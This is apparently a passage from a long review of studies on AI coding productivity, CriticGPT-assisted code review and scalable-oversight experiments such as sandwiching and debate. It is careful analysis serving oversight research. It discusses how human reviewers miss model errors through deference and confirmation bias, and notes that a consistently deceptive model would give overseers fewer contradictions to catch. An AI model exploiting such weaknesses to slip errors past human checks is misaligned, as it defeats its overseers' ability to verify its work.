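Withholding a few such tasks could hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer submits only the first nine tasks, the experiment will show no saving.

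Some developers did not finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none. If they abandoned the hardest ones, the average time without AI would look too short. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Developers who ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent ran, also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

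METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that its estimates of the speedup were probably too low. This is plausible, but the argument relies partly on developers' expectations about which tasks AI would help with most, and the first study had shown how wrong developers could be about AI. The first study may also have had a milder form of the same problem. One participant wrote in a LessWrong post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, that he had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI.

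A different problem would make the measured speed-up too large. *cyborg evals*, another LessWrong post, argues that engineers who have become used to AI are now slower without it than engineers were before such tools existed. The post does not measure this decline. If it is right, "the same developer without AI" has become a weaker baseline, and comparisons with it overstate how much AI has added to what programmers could do a few years ago. The baseline still suits a company that wants to know what would happen if its staff lost access to AI tomorrow.

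### Where measured speed-ups now stand

In METR's next approach, everyone works with AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which people were randomly assigned Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This measures the newer model's advantage over the older one, not the benefit of using AI over working without it. Like Peng's experiment, the pilot used a single task.

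Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a larger randomised trial of social scientists, many of whose projects involve writing code to analyse data. Researchers gave 400 people two months of access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Over six months, these people started 14% more empirical projects than a control group but did not submit or post more papers. METR had struggled to recruit AI enthusiasts, while this trial deliberately excluded them by taking only people who had not yet adopted coding agents.

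The control group could still use AI, and 35% of them used it for data analysis, compared with 42% of people with free access. The trial therefore measures the effect of offering a tool while AI use is spreading anyway, not how much researchers gain from using AI. Six months may also be too short for a new project to become a paper.

The largest recent data set on professional developers comes from Microsoft, where Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied command-line agents that carry out several steps by themselves. They used the output of developers who never used these agents to estimate what early adopters would have produced without them. Adopters merged 24% more pull requests than this estimate (interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain lasted for the four months studied. The study did not randomise access, so adopters may have differed in ways the method missed, although the same method found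 almost no effect (−1.1%) at a date before the rollout. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools. Its engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is a gain over older AI tools, not over working without AI.

The next table converts the main results for programming and the METR pilot to multiples of baseline output. For example, developers who take 19% longer complete 0.84 times as much work in the same time.

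| Study | Compared with | Published result | Output relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | No Copilot | 56% less time | 2.26 (1.27 to 9.1) |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | No AI | 21% less time | 1.27 |
| Cui and colleagues, three companies | No Copilot | 26% more tasks | 1.26 |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | AI forbidden | 19% more time | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
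| Becker and colleagues, late 2025, returning developers | AI forbidden | 18% less time | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Becker and colleagues, late 2025, new developers | AI forbidden | 4% less time | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues, early 2026 | Expected output without command-line agents | 24% more pull requests | 1.24 (1.15 to 1.34) |
| METR pilot, 2026 | An older model | 45% less time | 1.8 |

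Several of these figures are close to 1.25, but they do not confirm one another, because they come from different tools and baselines. None comes from a comparison of the newest models with no AI. Even so, the direction of the evidence has changed since METR's first study, and it would be a mistake to cite that study's 19% slowdown as an estimate of the effect of current tools.

Gains also remain uneven. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports on two days of tests in industry, in which developers with an AI agent did not complete more tasks or work faster. They did as well or better with the agent on both days for only one task, which involved writing highly repetitive code.

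Faster coding does not always mean that a company produces more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Both kinds of tool raised coding productivity, but software output did not rise to match. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which colleagues check changes before accepting them. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. A study that stops timing when the code is written leaves out this extra work.

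## Contractors reviewing code with OpenAI's CriticGPT

Code review, the bottleneck in those firms, is also part of how AI companies train their models. OpenAI pays contractors to rate ChatGPT's answers and trains the model to give answers they would rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the contractors overlook a bug, the training rewards buggy code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model called CriticGPT could help contractors find more bugs. This was an early test of scalable oversight on real training data. Earlier experiments had mostly used multiple-choice questions about short stories that the judges had not read.

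### Flaws in summaries

The study built on work by another OpenAI team. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to point out flaws in summaries. Paid labelers then wrote as many criticisms of each summary as they could, either alone or after seeing up to eight from the model. They wrote about 50% more with the model's help.

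A longer list of criticisms is not necessarily better, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Labelers found the flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it, a gain of 18 percentage points. Saunders and colleagues describe this as finding the flaws "50% more often", although 45 is 67% more than 27. Each rate has a standard error of 5 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 4 to 32 points if the two rates are independent.

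The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the criticisms made with help valid, compared with 73% of those made without it, so the labelers did not accept bad criticisms indiscriminately. But most of the criticisms in the assisted group came directly from the model, and labelers edited only 15% of the model criticisms they used. Saunders and colleagues do not report how often the model's own list included the planted flaw, so we can't tell whether the labelers added anything to it.

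The study also had no second reader as a baseline. If two unaided people each find 27% of the flaws and their misses are independent, together they will find 47%. The figure would be lower if they tended to miss the same flaws, but a second person might still have helped nearly as much as the model did. The model would be much cheaper than a second person, since labelers took only slightly longer with its help.

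### How OpenAI trained and tested CriticGPT

CriticGPT belongs to the GPT-4 family, like the version of ChatGPT whose code it reviewed. Training and using it involved four steps:

1. A contractor takes code that ChatGPT wrote, inserts a subtle bug and describes the bug as if they had found it in a review. They also check that an existing critic model misses it in at least one of three attempts.
2. The contractor ranks several critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from their own description of the bug.
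3. The researchers train a second model to predict these rankings, then train CriticGPT to write critiques that the second model scores highly.
4. When CriticGPT reviews new code, a search procedure generates 28 candidate critiques and chooses one by balancing its predicted score against the number of problems it lists.

Contractors reviewed code either alone or starting from a critique that CriticGPT had written. Those who started from a critique could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. Other contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They scored each from 1 to 7 for overall quality, for whether it missed any clear and severe problem, and for whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks.

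The contractors had a median of five years' self-reported Python experience and took about 50 minutes per review. They could run the code and look things up. McAleese and colleagues state that this group represents the people who rate ChatGPT's answers, not the best possible human performance. The group is therefore a suitable baseline for OpenAI's own training process, but a weaker one for claims about what people in general can check.

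The researchers used two sets of bugs. Contractors had inserted the bugs in the first set. The second set contained mistakes that ChatGPT had made naturally and a contractor had already caught. That favours people, because it leaves out the mistakes they tend to miss. The inserted bugs were harder and more severe, but CriticGPT had trained on bugs of that kind.

### Four comparisons

| Comparison | Result |
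|---|---|
| CriticGPT against an unaided contractor | Raters preferred CriticGPT's critique 62.8% of the time on natural bugs and over 80% on inserted ones |
| Team against an unaided contractor | Raters preferred the team's critique 60.4% of the time on natural bugs |
| Team against CriticGPT, on bugs caught | About the same |
| Team against CriticGPT, on bugs invented | The team invented fewer, but more than unaided contractors did |

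CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. Ordinary ChatGPT did too when prompted to act as a critic, so much of the advantage over people did not depend on CriticGPT's special training. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments. The contractors also sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard to find. If short reviews were the main problem, asking or paying contractors for more thorough ones might have narrowed the gap without any AI.

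McAleese and colleagues give one of two readings of the team results, writing that teams "move beyond the model-only frontier". A critic that lists more problems catches more real bugs but also invents more. The researchers produced a range of critics, from cautious to thorough, by changing how strongly the search favoured long critiques. The teams were more thorough than any of these critics that had a similar rate of invented bugs and nitpicks. This comparison is good because it shows that contractors did more than shorten the critique, which the search could have done without them.

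Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind came to a less favourable conclusion than OpenAI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a paper on their own fact-checking experiments, they write that CriticGPT could not help the team exceed "the AI's own performance". This is true of the number of bugs caught, but OpenAI's conclusion holds for the balance between bugs caught and bugs invented.

The contractors' edits help explain both results. Contractors often kept the model's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added new ones, so they mostly filtered its output. Filtering can remove false alarms but cannot find bugs the model missed, which is a serious limitation for oversight.

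### What "60% of the time" means

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement of the study, opens by claiming that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This is a preference rate, the share of comparisons in which raters scored the critique written with help above the one written without it, with ties counted as half a win. Two equally good reviewers would each get 50%, so 60% should be compared with 50%, not zero.

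McAleese and colleagues convert preference rates to Elo ratings, a scale best known from chess. If A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), then:

Preference rate for A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) ÷ 400))

R(A) − R(B) = 400 × log₁₀(rate ÷ (1 − rate))

A preference rate of 60% corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points, 63% to about 92, and 80% to about 241. The conversion also allows a rough comparison between the team and CriticGPT alone, which the researchers did not report. Based on the unrounded rates for natural bugs, CriticGPT leads unaided contractors by 91 points and the team leads them by 73. The 18-point gap implies that raters would prefer CriticGPT's critique to the team's about 53% of the time.

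The two rates are too close to show whether CriticGPT or the team did better. The published intervals are only 69% confidence intervals, or about one standard error either way. The usual 95% intervals would run from about 58% to 67% for CriticGPT and from 56% to 65% for the team. Both exclude 50%, so both did better than unaided contractors, but the intervals largely overlap. The overall scores were meant to penalise invented bugs and nitpicks, so they should already reflect the team's removal of some of them. The comparison gives no evidence that raters found the team's critiques better overall than CriticGPT's.

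A preference rate also doesn't measure how much better the preferred critique was. The team would get 60% if its critique were better on 60 tasks out of 100 and worse on 40. It would also get 60% if it caught a disastrous bug on 20 tasks and tied on the other 80, or if it only avoided a nitpick on those 20. If critique quality were normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, 60.4% would correspond to a standardised difference of about 0.37, between the conventional small and medium effects. Raters often disagreed about which critique was better, which pushes the rate towards 50%, so the true difference in quality could be larger.

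These figures are easy to misread. Heise's news story *CriticGPT* says that people who code with both models perform 60% better than people who use only ChatGPT. But the contractors were reviewing code, not writing it, the comparison group had no AI help, and 60% was how often the assisted contractors' critiques were preferred. The 63% figure is used for two different comparisons. In the paper's abstract, it is how often raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to contractors' critiques, while in OpenAI's announcement it is how often they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's. Both are correct, because the two rates, 62.8% and 62.7%, round to 63%.

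### A second reviewer or a stronger one

McAleese and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative to giving a contractor CriticGPT, which is to have a second contractor review the same code. Merging the two contractors' critiques would catch every bug that either found and would probably add few false alarms, since unaided contractors invented far fewer bugs than the models did. A second contractor might not have matched CriticGPT on the inserted bugs, where its lead was large, but the human-AI team's advantage would probably have been smaller against this baseline.

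OpenAI also checked ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless". Most of this data was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem in an answer, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time.

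This suggests that CriticGPT is good at directing people to answers worth rechecking. But the 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so it does not show that reviewers find four times as many problems with its help. If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of all answers, reviewers would find problems in 6% of all answers, the same share as second contractors found unaided, though with a quarter as many human reviews. The reviewers had also just read an argument that the answer was flawed, which might have swayed some of them.

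Stronger engineers could change the results more. McAleese and colleagues write that some people could surely outperform the models of the time. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested 29 developers with a median of 10 years' programming experience. The developers reviewed small programs containing planted problems, either from scratch or starting from a GPT-4 review. The median reviewer found 50% of the problems in both conditions, while GPT-4's reviews alone contained 42% on average.

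The developers with AI help reported more problems in total (11.8 on average, compared with 7.7), but the extra ones were mostly minor. These developers concentrated on the lines that the AI had flagged, and they saved no time. If they had reviewed the code alone and then added GPT-4's list, they would have reported about 71% of the planted problems, assuming that they and GPT-4 missed problems independently. The real figure would be lower because developers and GPT-4 tend to miss the same problems, but the estimate is a reason to test Tufano and colleagues' recommendation to show people the AI's review only after they have submitted their own.

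This experiment leaves open whether CriticGPT would help experienced engineers. It used GPT-4 without special training as a critic, and most of the planted problems concerned documentation or structure rather than bugs. The sample was also small, with 24 reviews per condition. In the researchers' model, the odds of finding a planted problem are almost exactly the same with and without AI, but the 95% interval for the odds with AI runs from half to twice the odds without it. A reviewer who would find 50% of the problems alone could therefore find anywhere from 33% to 66% with help.

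McAleese and colleagues also describe a more direct test of oversight in an appendix. They gave contractors two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct one and could not run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve their accuracy.

The researchers suspect that the test was uneven because they sampled many solutions to find one that worked but generated only one critique of each. More computing power for the critic might have helped. Even so, this was their only test that scored people's final judgments against a known right answer, and OpenAI's announcement did not mention it.

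### Code review since CriticGPT

OpenAI has since built a code reviewer into Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT was not suitable for practical deployment. The newer reviewer can run code and read the whole project. It accepts missing some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. The team gives a formula for the value of a comment:

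Value = P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20 (all hypothetical figures). A comment is then worth making only if it has a better than 37.5% chance of being right. On this view, the contractors who deleted CriticGPT's invented bugs did something useful, even though they caught no more real ones.

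But Trębacz and colleagues argue for the opposite priority in training, where OpenAI relies on automated checks. There they try to catch as many mistakes as possible and tolerate false alarms. CriticGPT was meant to improve training data, so by that standard the number of bugs caught matters more, and the team caught no more bugs than the model did. But a person who believes a false alarm may do more damage than an oversensitive automated check, so the same priority might not suit human raters.

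When the Codex reviewer leaves a comment, authors change their code in 52.7% of cases. Developers therefore find many of the comments worth acting on, but the rate doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses or how many a colleague would have caught anyway. The rate also varies greatly between settings. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted only 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions, a significantly lower share than for human reviewers, and the adopted AI suggestions added more length and complexity to the code than the human ones did. The two rates are not directly comparable, since an author can respond to a comment without adopting the exact change it suggests.

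Other recent work on AI code review mostly records what developers prefer and how they behave. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at a Swedish company in which developers generally preferred an AI review at the start, depending on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey in which 2,590 developers said AI made their reviews faster and better, but those who used it found it no easier to keep up with the changes awaiting review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies of AI-written code have reached opposite conclusions about review effort from the same data set, depending on which agents and projects they included.

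*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined changes that AI agents had submitted to popular software projects and found no recorded human participation in the review of 84% of them, though some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. Where nobody did, the relevant baseline for an assisted human reviewer is AI review alone or no review at all. In those cases, McAleese and colleagues' comparison of the team with CriticGPT alone is more informative than the 60% that OpenAI announced, which compares people with AI to people without it.

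## Non-experts checking answers by questioning a chatbot

OpenAI's contractors could read the code they reviewed, but oversight is harder when reviewers can't judge an answer themselves and the only expert they can ask is the AI under review. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, an early and influential test of this situation, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people hard questions and an unreliable chatbot. People using the chatbot did better than people alone or the chatbot alone. A later team reanalysed the transcripts, ran two experiments of its own, and found no such advantage.

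### The sandwiching design

Bowman's team, most of them at Anthropic, based the experiment on sandwiching, a method the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The name refers to the AI's place between non-experts, who are less capable than it is, and experts, who are more capable. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the AI without any help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. When the non-experts are satisfied, the experts grade the result. If it is poor, the researchers change how the non-experts work with the AI and try again. The goal is an approach that works the first time without experts, because nobody will be able to grade an AI that outperforms the best experts.

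Bowman and colleagues simplified this by letting participants chat with the model but not retrain it, and by using answer keys in place of experts. They used two sets of four-option questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

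The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited ten people, five for each set. Each person answered 100 questions with the chatbot and then a different 100 without it. The researchers dropped the person in each group who scored highest without the chatbot, so the results come from four people per set.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Vote of four people alone | 66.0% | 50.0% |
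| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The votes gave more weight to confident answers. One person with the model scored 18 points higher than one person alone on MMLU and 28 points higher on QuALITY. Complementarity was about 10 points on both sets against the best prompting method, but it would have been 18 points if Bowman and colleagues had used only the model's direct answers as the baseline.

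The introduction also mentions a gain of "up to 36 points" over unaided people, which comes from comparing a vote of four assisted people with a vote of four unaided people on QuALITY. On MMLU, a vote of unaided people matched the best-prompted model and gained almost half as much as one person did from using the chatbot.

The two people Bowman and colleagues excluded had scored 84% and 89% unaided, higher than the model. The design calls for people who know less than the model, so there was a reason to exclude them. Keeping them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%. The researchers acknowledge that the exclusion makes it harder to notice cases where the model doesn't help. The remaining eight people each scored above 71% with the model, so their lead over the model alone does not depend on one talented participant. But eight people are too few to show how much others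 would gain.

### What Bowman and colleagues claimed

Bowman and colleagues presented the experiment as a proof of concept. They claimed that researchers could already study scalable oversight with existing models, and that people could get useful help from a model that often made mistakes. They did not claim that chatting with a model is a satisfactory way to oversee more capable ones, and they gave six reasons for caution.

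Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Real overseers often could not learn this way. Participants also sometimes accepted confident, plausible claims that were false. When the assisted group's combined confidence reached the maximum of 99%, its answer was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Reviewers that confident are unlikely to look for the remaining errors.

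Some participants said they tested the model by asking about each option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between to keep its earlier answers from biasing later ones. Others said they asked for individual facts before asking for an answer. These accounts made skilful questioning seem a natural explanation for the team's success.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

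Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, proposed a simpler explanation for the MMLU result. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the others. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share K of the questions, and the model is right on a share A of all questions, whether or not the person knows them. Then:

Team's accuracy = K + (1 − K) × A

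Team's lead over the model = K × (1 − A)

Bowman's participants scored 57.2% alone, which is what people would score on four-option questions if they knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest. If they used the model's direct answer instead of guessing, they would score 75.6%, close to the 75.4% that participants actually scored with the model. The match is partly luck, since models probably do worse on questions that people also find hard. But the calculation shows that participants could have beaten both baselines without catching any of the model's errors on questions they couldn't already answer.

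The second formula shows why this advantage shrinks as models learn more. If people still know 43% of the answers, their lead over a model that is right 57% of the time is 18 points. The lead falls to 4 points when the model is right 90% of the time and to 0.4 points at 99%. If the model knows everything the person knows, the lead is zero. The team's score keeps rising, which could look like better oversight, but people repeat all of the model's errors on the questions they cannot answer themselves.

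The length of people's conversations is the evidence that they used this strategy. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on MMLU questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. They were most accurate on questions where they sent none. The pattern was clearer in data that Bowman's team shared from their replication with a stronger model, where participants averaged 3.6 messages for right answers and 5.8 for wrong ones.

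This is suggestive, but people also tend to ask more about hard questions, so long conversations could be associated with wrong answers even if every message helped. The tests treated 399 answers as independent, although they came from four people answering the same 100 questions. Some of the weaker results (p = 0.04) might not be significant in an analysis that accounted for this. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy may explain some of the gain, which is fair.

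On QuALITY, they found no relationship between conversation length and accuracy. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, a shorter conference version of the work, write that the strategy would not have been useful on this set because people had no time to read the stories. But it may have helped somewhat, since unaided people scored 49%, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so they could find or infer some answers in five minutes. By the same calculation, people who answered those questions themselves and otherwise copied the model would have scored 72%, compared with the 77% people actually scored.

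The QuALITY results are still better evidence than the MMLU results that participants actually checked the model's answers. On QuALITY, participants reported asking the model for a quotation and then searching the story for it, which let them test the model against an independent source. They had no such source on MMLU.

### 192 people and a model that was right 75% of the time

Recchia and colleagues designed their first experiment so that prior knowledge would help very little. They recruited 192 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers chose each participant's four questions so that the model had answered three of them correctly when asked directly beforehand.

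Participants first gave their own answer and how likely they thought it was to be right. They then questioned the chatbot, without using the internet, and gave a final answer. The instructions said that the chatbot was usually but not always right, and included the questioning techniques that Bowman's participants had recommended. People typically spent about seven minutes on each question.

People with the chatbot were right 71% of the time (interval 68% to 74%), significantly less often than the chatbot alone, which was right 75% of the time. The researchers had predicted that people with the chatbot would be more accurate.

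| Assisted accuracy (71%) compared with | Result |
|---|---|
| People's first answers (55%) | 16 points higher |
| The same, as a relative gain in accuracy | 29% |
| The same, as a reduction in errors | 36% |
| Always deferring to the model's direct answer (75%) | 4 points lower |

A study without the last comparison could have reported that talking to a chatbot cut people's errors by more than a third.

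The published counts roughly explain the 4-point difference. The model's direct answer was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions participants faced, and participants got 72 of those right, more than a third. Their overall accuracy implies that they got about 100 of the other 576 wrong. That number is larger than 72 because the model's correct answers were three times as common as its errors.

People caught the model's error through questioning in only 40 of the 72 rescues, by drawing out contradictions, piecing together information from several questions, or both. In another 20, the chatbot gave the right answer during the conversation, despite having answered wrongly beforehand. In the other 12, people slipped, broke the rules, already knew the answer or learned nothing useful. The 40 cases make up about a fifth of the model's errors, which is evidence that people have a real but limited ability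 to catch them. A model that deceived consistently, or was consistently mistaken, would give people fewer contradictions to find.

Because the chatbot's answers changed, 75% is also only an approximate deference baseline for the actual conversations. The researchers would have to score what the chatbot told each participant to find out how someone who always believed it would have done.

### Showing arguments for both answers

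Before their conversation, half of the participants read two short arguments by the model, one for each option. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others. Recchia and colleagues found that the arguments did not significantly increase how much people improved on their first answers (p = 0.43).

On questions where the model's direct answer was wrong, though, people who saw both arguments were significantly more accurate (p < 0.001). They also moved less towards the model's answer overall. The researchers did not find a matching loss of accuracy on questions where the model was right. This is the experiment's most encouraging result for oversight, but it came from an exploratory analysis, and each person faced only one question the model had answered wrongly. It needs a new experiment designed to test it.

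People who saw both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall, with a Brier score of 0.376 compared with 0.329 for the others (lower is better). The researchers say this is because the others trusted the model more, and the model was usually right.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

One weakness of the first experiment was that people had little time and no outside sources. For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 British freelancers through Upwork and gave them 48 questions each over several weeks. The topics were similar, except that surgery replaced medicine and translation replaced Lojban grammar. Each person gave an initial probability, read an answer with reasoning by GPT-4, and gave a second probability. They then searched the internet for about 20 minutes, without using AI, before giving a final one. GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions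 correctly, so always deferring to it would again have scored 75%.

About half of the freelancers also received six research questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer. For example, when an answer depended on the meaning of a Lojban word, GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact translation. This guidance did not help, as freelancers who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74% (p = 0.19).

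The spread of scores is consistent with the guidance having an effect anywhere from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of 1, so the experiment is good evidence against a sizeable benefit from this guidance on these questions. Better guidance might work, since experts thought only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions on the questions it got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

The first 67 freelancers did significantly worse with the guidance (72% compared with 74%), but the other 39 did not. The reason for the difference is unclear, because the second group was small and the researchers had changed the instructions and added a $15 bonus per correct answer between the two groups.

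### Ten people with only a search engine

Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who answered the same 48 questions using web search and no AI. They averaged 73%, the same as the freelancers who had GPT-4's answer and its guidance, but ten people are too few to show that the AI added nothing.

The scores of the 10 people using search alone had a standard deviation of 12 points, so the standard error of their average is 12 ÷ √10, or 3.8 points. With so few people, a 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, so it runs from 64% to 82%. People using search alone could be anywhere from 10 points worse to 8 points better than the freelancers who saw GPT-4's answer without extra guidance.

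Even if the spread of scores stayed the same, estimating the search-only average to within 3 points would take more than 60 people. The researchers also did not assign the ten people at random or plan the comparison in advance, and they call it exploratory.

The group is large enough to support a weaker conclusion. The freelancers in the main experiment initially gave the correct answer only slightly better than even odds. Even the bottom of the interval, 64%, is well above that, so people can learn a lot about these questions from a search engine. An unaided person who answers straight away is therefore a weak baseline for someone with AI help, 20 minutes and the internet. Comparing the two would credit the AI with a gain of about 20 points, much of which people could probably have achieved without it.

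The ten's scores also varied much more than the others'. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 freelancers who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Among the freelancers without extra guidance, the standard deviation was just 4 points, as would happen if most people adopted the same answers from GPT-4. Using GPT-4 may have raised the scores of the weakest researchers and lowered those of the strongest, but with ten people this is only a guess.

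### Why research made people surer of wrong answers

After reading GPT-4's answer, the freelancers had 20 minutes to check whether it was right. On average, they ended up more confident in it, even on the 12 questions where it was wrong. Their confidence rose less on those questions than on the others, so the research helped them somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Participants' explanations fit this account, as many became more confident when they found nothing in their research that specifically contradicted the model. On a question where Option B was correct, one participant wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

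It can be reasonable to become more confident in an answer when a search finds nothing that contradicts it. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI is right 75% of the time, and that a search turns up a contradiction for 40% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Someone who starts with 75% confidence in an answer should raise it to 83% after finding no contradiction and lower it to 27% after finding one. Across all the wrong answers, average confidence should fall to about 60%, because the large drops outweigh the small rises.

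The freelancers' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead. Either they gave too much weight to finding nothing, or the evidence online was unusually misleading on these 12 questions. The second is possible because GPT-4 may have gone wrong on questions where common sources are confusing. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to research the same questions with or without seeing the AI's answer first.

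*What's the Difference?* (2026) found a similar asymmetry in an experiment on medical self-diagnosis. People became more confident when an AI agreed with their diagnosis but barely less confident when it disagreed. Many also dropped their own diagnosis for the AI's. The researchers concluded that people showed both confirmation bias and automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine is right.

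Asking reviewers to do more checking could make them more confident that the AI's wrong answers are right, which is a worry for oversight. This could happen even if they aren't shown the AI's answer, because reviewers who know that a system is usually right and can guess its answer may start with the same bias as those who are shown it. Recchia and colleagues suggest showing judges the AI's answer first in some experiments, to test whether an oversight method still works despite the bias.

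### What the authors concede

Recchia and colleagues write that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". They tested two simple methods on two-option questions and did not try stronger methods, such as debates with several rounds. Expert judges might show less confirmation bias than lay people. Some participants may not have tried very hard, and at least one freelancer passed the work to someone else.

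The models are also old. Newer ones might give better research guidance, but they would also cover more of what the participants know, so people would have less room to beat them by relying on their own knowledge. Bowman's replication used a stronger model, so we can test this by checking whether the team's lead over the model was smaller there than in the original.

Researchers still use sandwiching. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who ask an AI to build software but lack the expertise to specify or check it, and compares their results with what expert supervision could achieve. Expert supervision is a demanding standard, but non-experts could come close to it just because the model is already good. Such studies therefore also need a score for the model without non-expert supervision.

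Recchia and colleagues recommend testing oversight methods against "open consultancy", in which an AI chooses the answer it prefers and argues for it to a human judge. In 2026, they knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had done better than judges in open consultancy with a frontier model.

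## People judging debates between AI models

In those experiments, people heard from only one AI. In debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable AIs defend opposite answers to a question, usually over several rounds, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which is right. Developers would train the AIs to win. The proposal rests on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If so, an AI's best strategy is to tell the truth, and people could supervise AIs that know far more than they do.

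### What researchers compare debate with

Researchers usually test debate on two-option questions with known answers. They compare the judges' accuracy with their accuracy under one or more of these arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the judge gets | Score from always accepting the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No help | The question and the two options | No AI answer to accept |
| Assigned consultancy | One AI arguing for an answer that researchers picked at random | 50% |
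| Open consultancy | One AI arguing for the answer it prefers | The AI's own accuracy |
| Arguments for both sides | One argument for each answer, without rebuttals | No single answer to accept |

Half the participants in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment read arguments for both sides before talking to the chatbot. Bowman's experiment was close to open consultancy, since the model gave its own best answer.

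The two kinds of consultancy can look identical to a judge, but they set very different standards. In both:

Judge's accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here s is the share of questions on which the consultant argues for the right answer, a is the judge's accuracy on those questions, and b is the judge's accuracy on the rest. For a judge who always defers, a is 100% and b is zero, so the score is s. With assigned consultancy, s is 50%, but it is 75% if a model that is right 75% of the time picks its own answer. A debate that brought judges to 70% accuracy would beat the first baseline by 20 points and fall 5 points short of the second.

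### Early experiments and hidden texts

Parrish and colleagues ran early tests with human debaters and judges in 2022, using questions from QuALITY, the set of long stories that Bowman's team also used. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither one nor two rounds of argument significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

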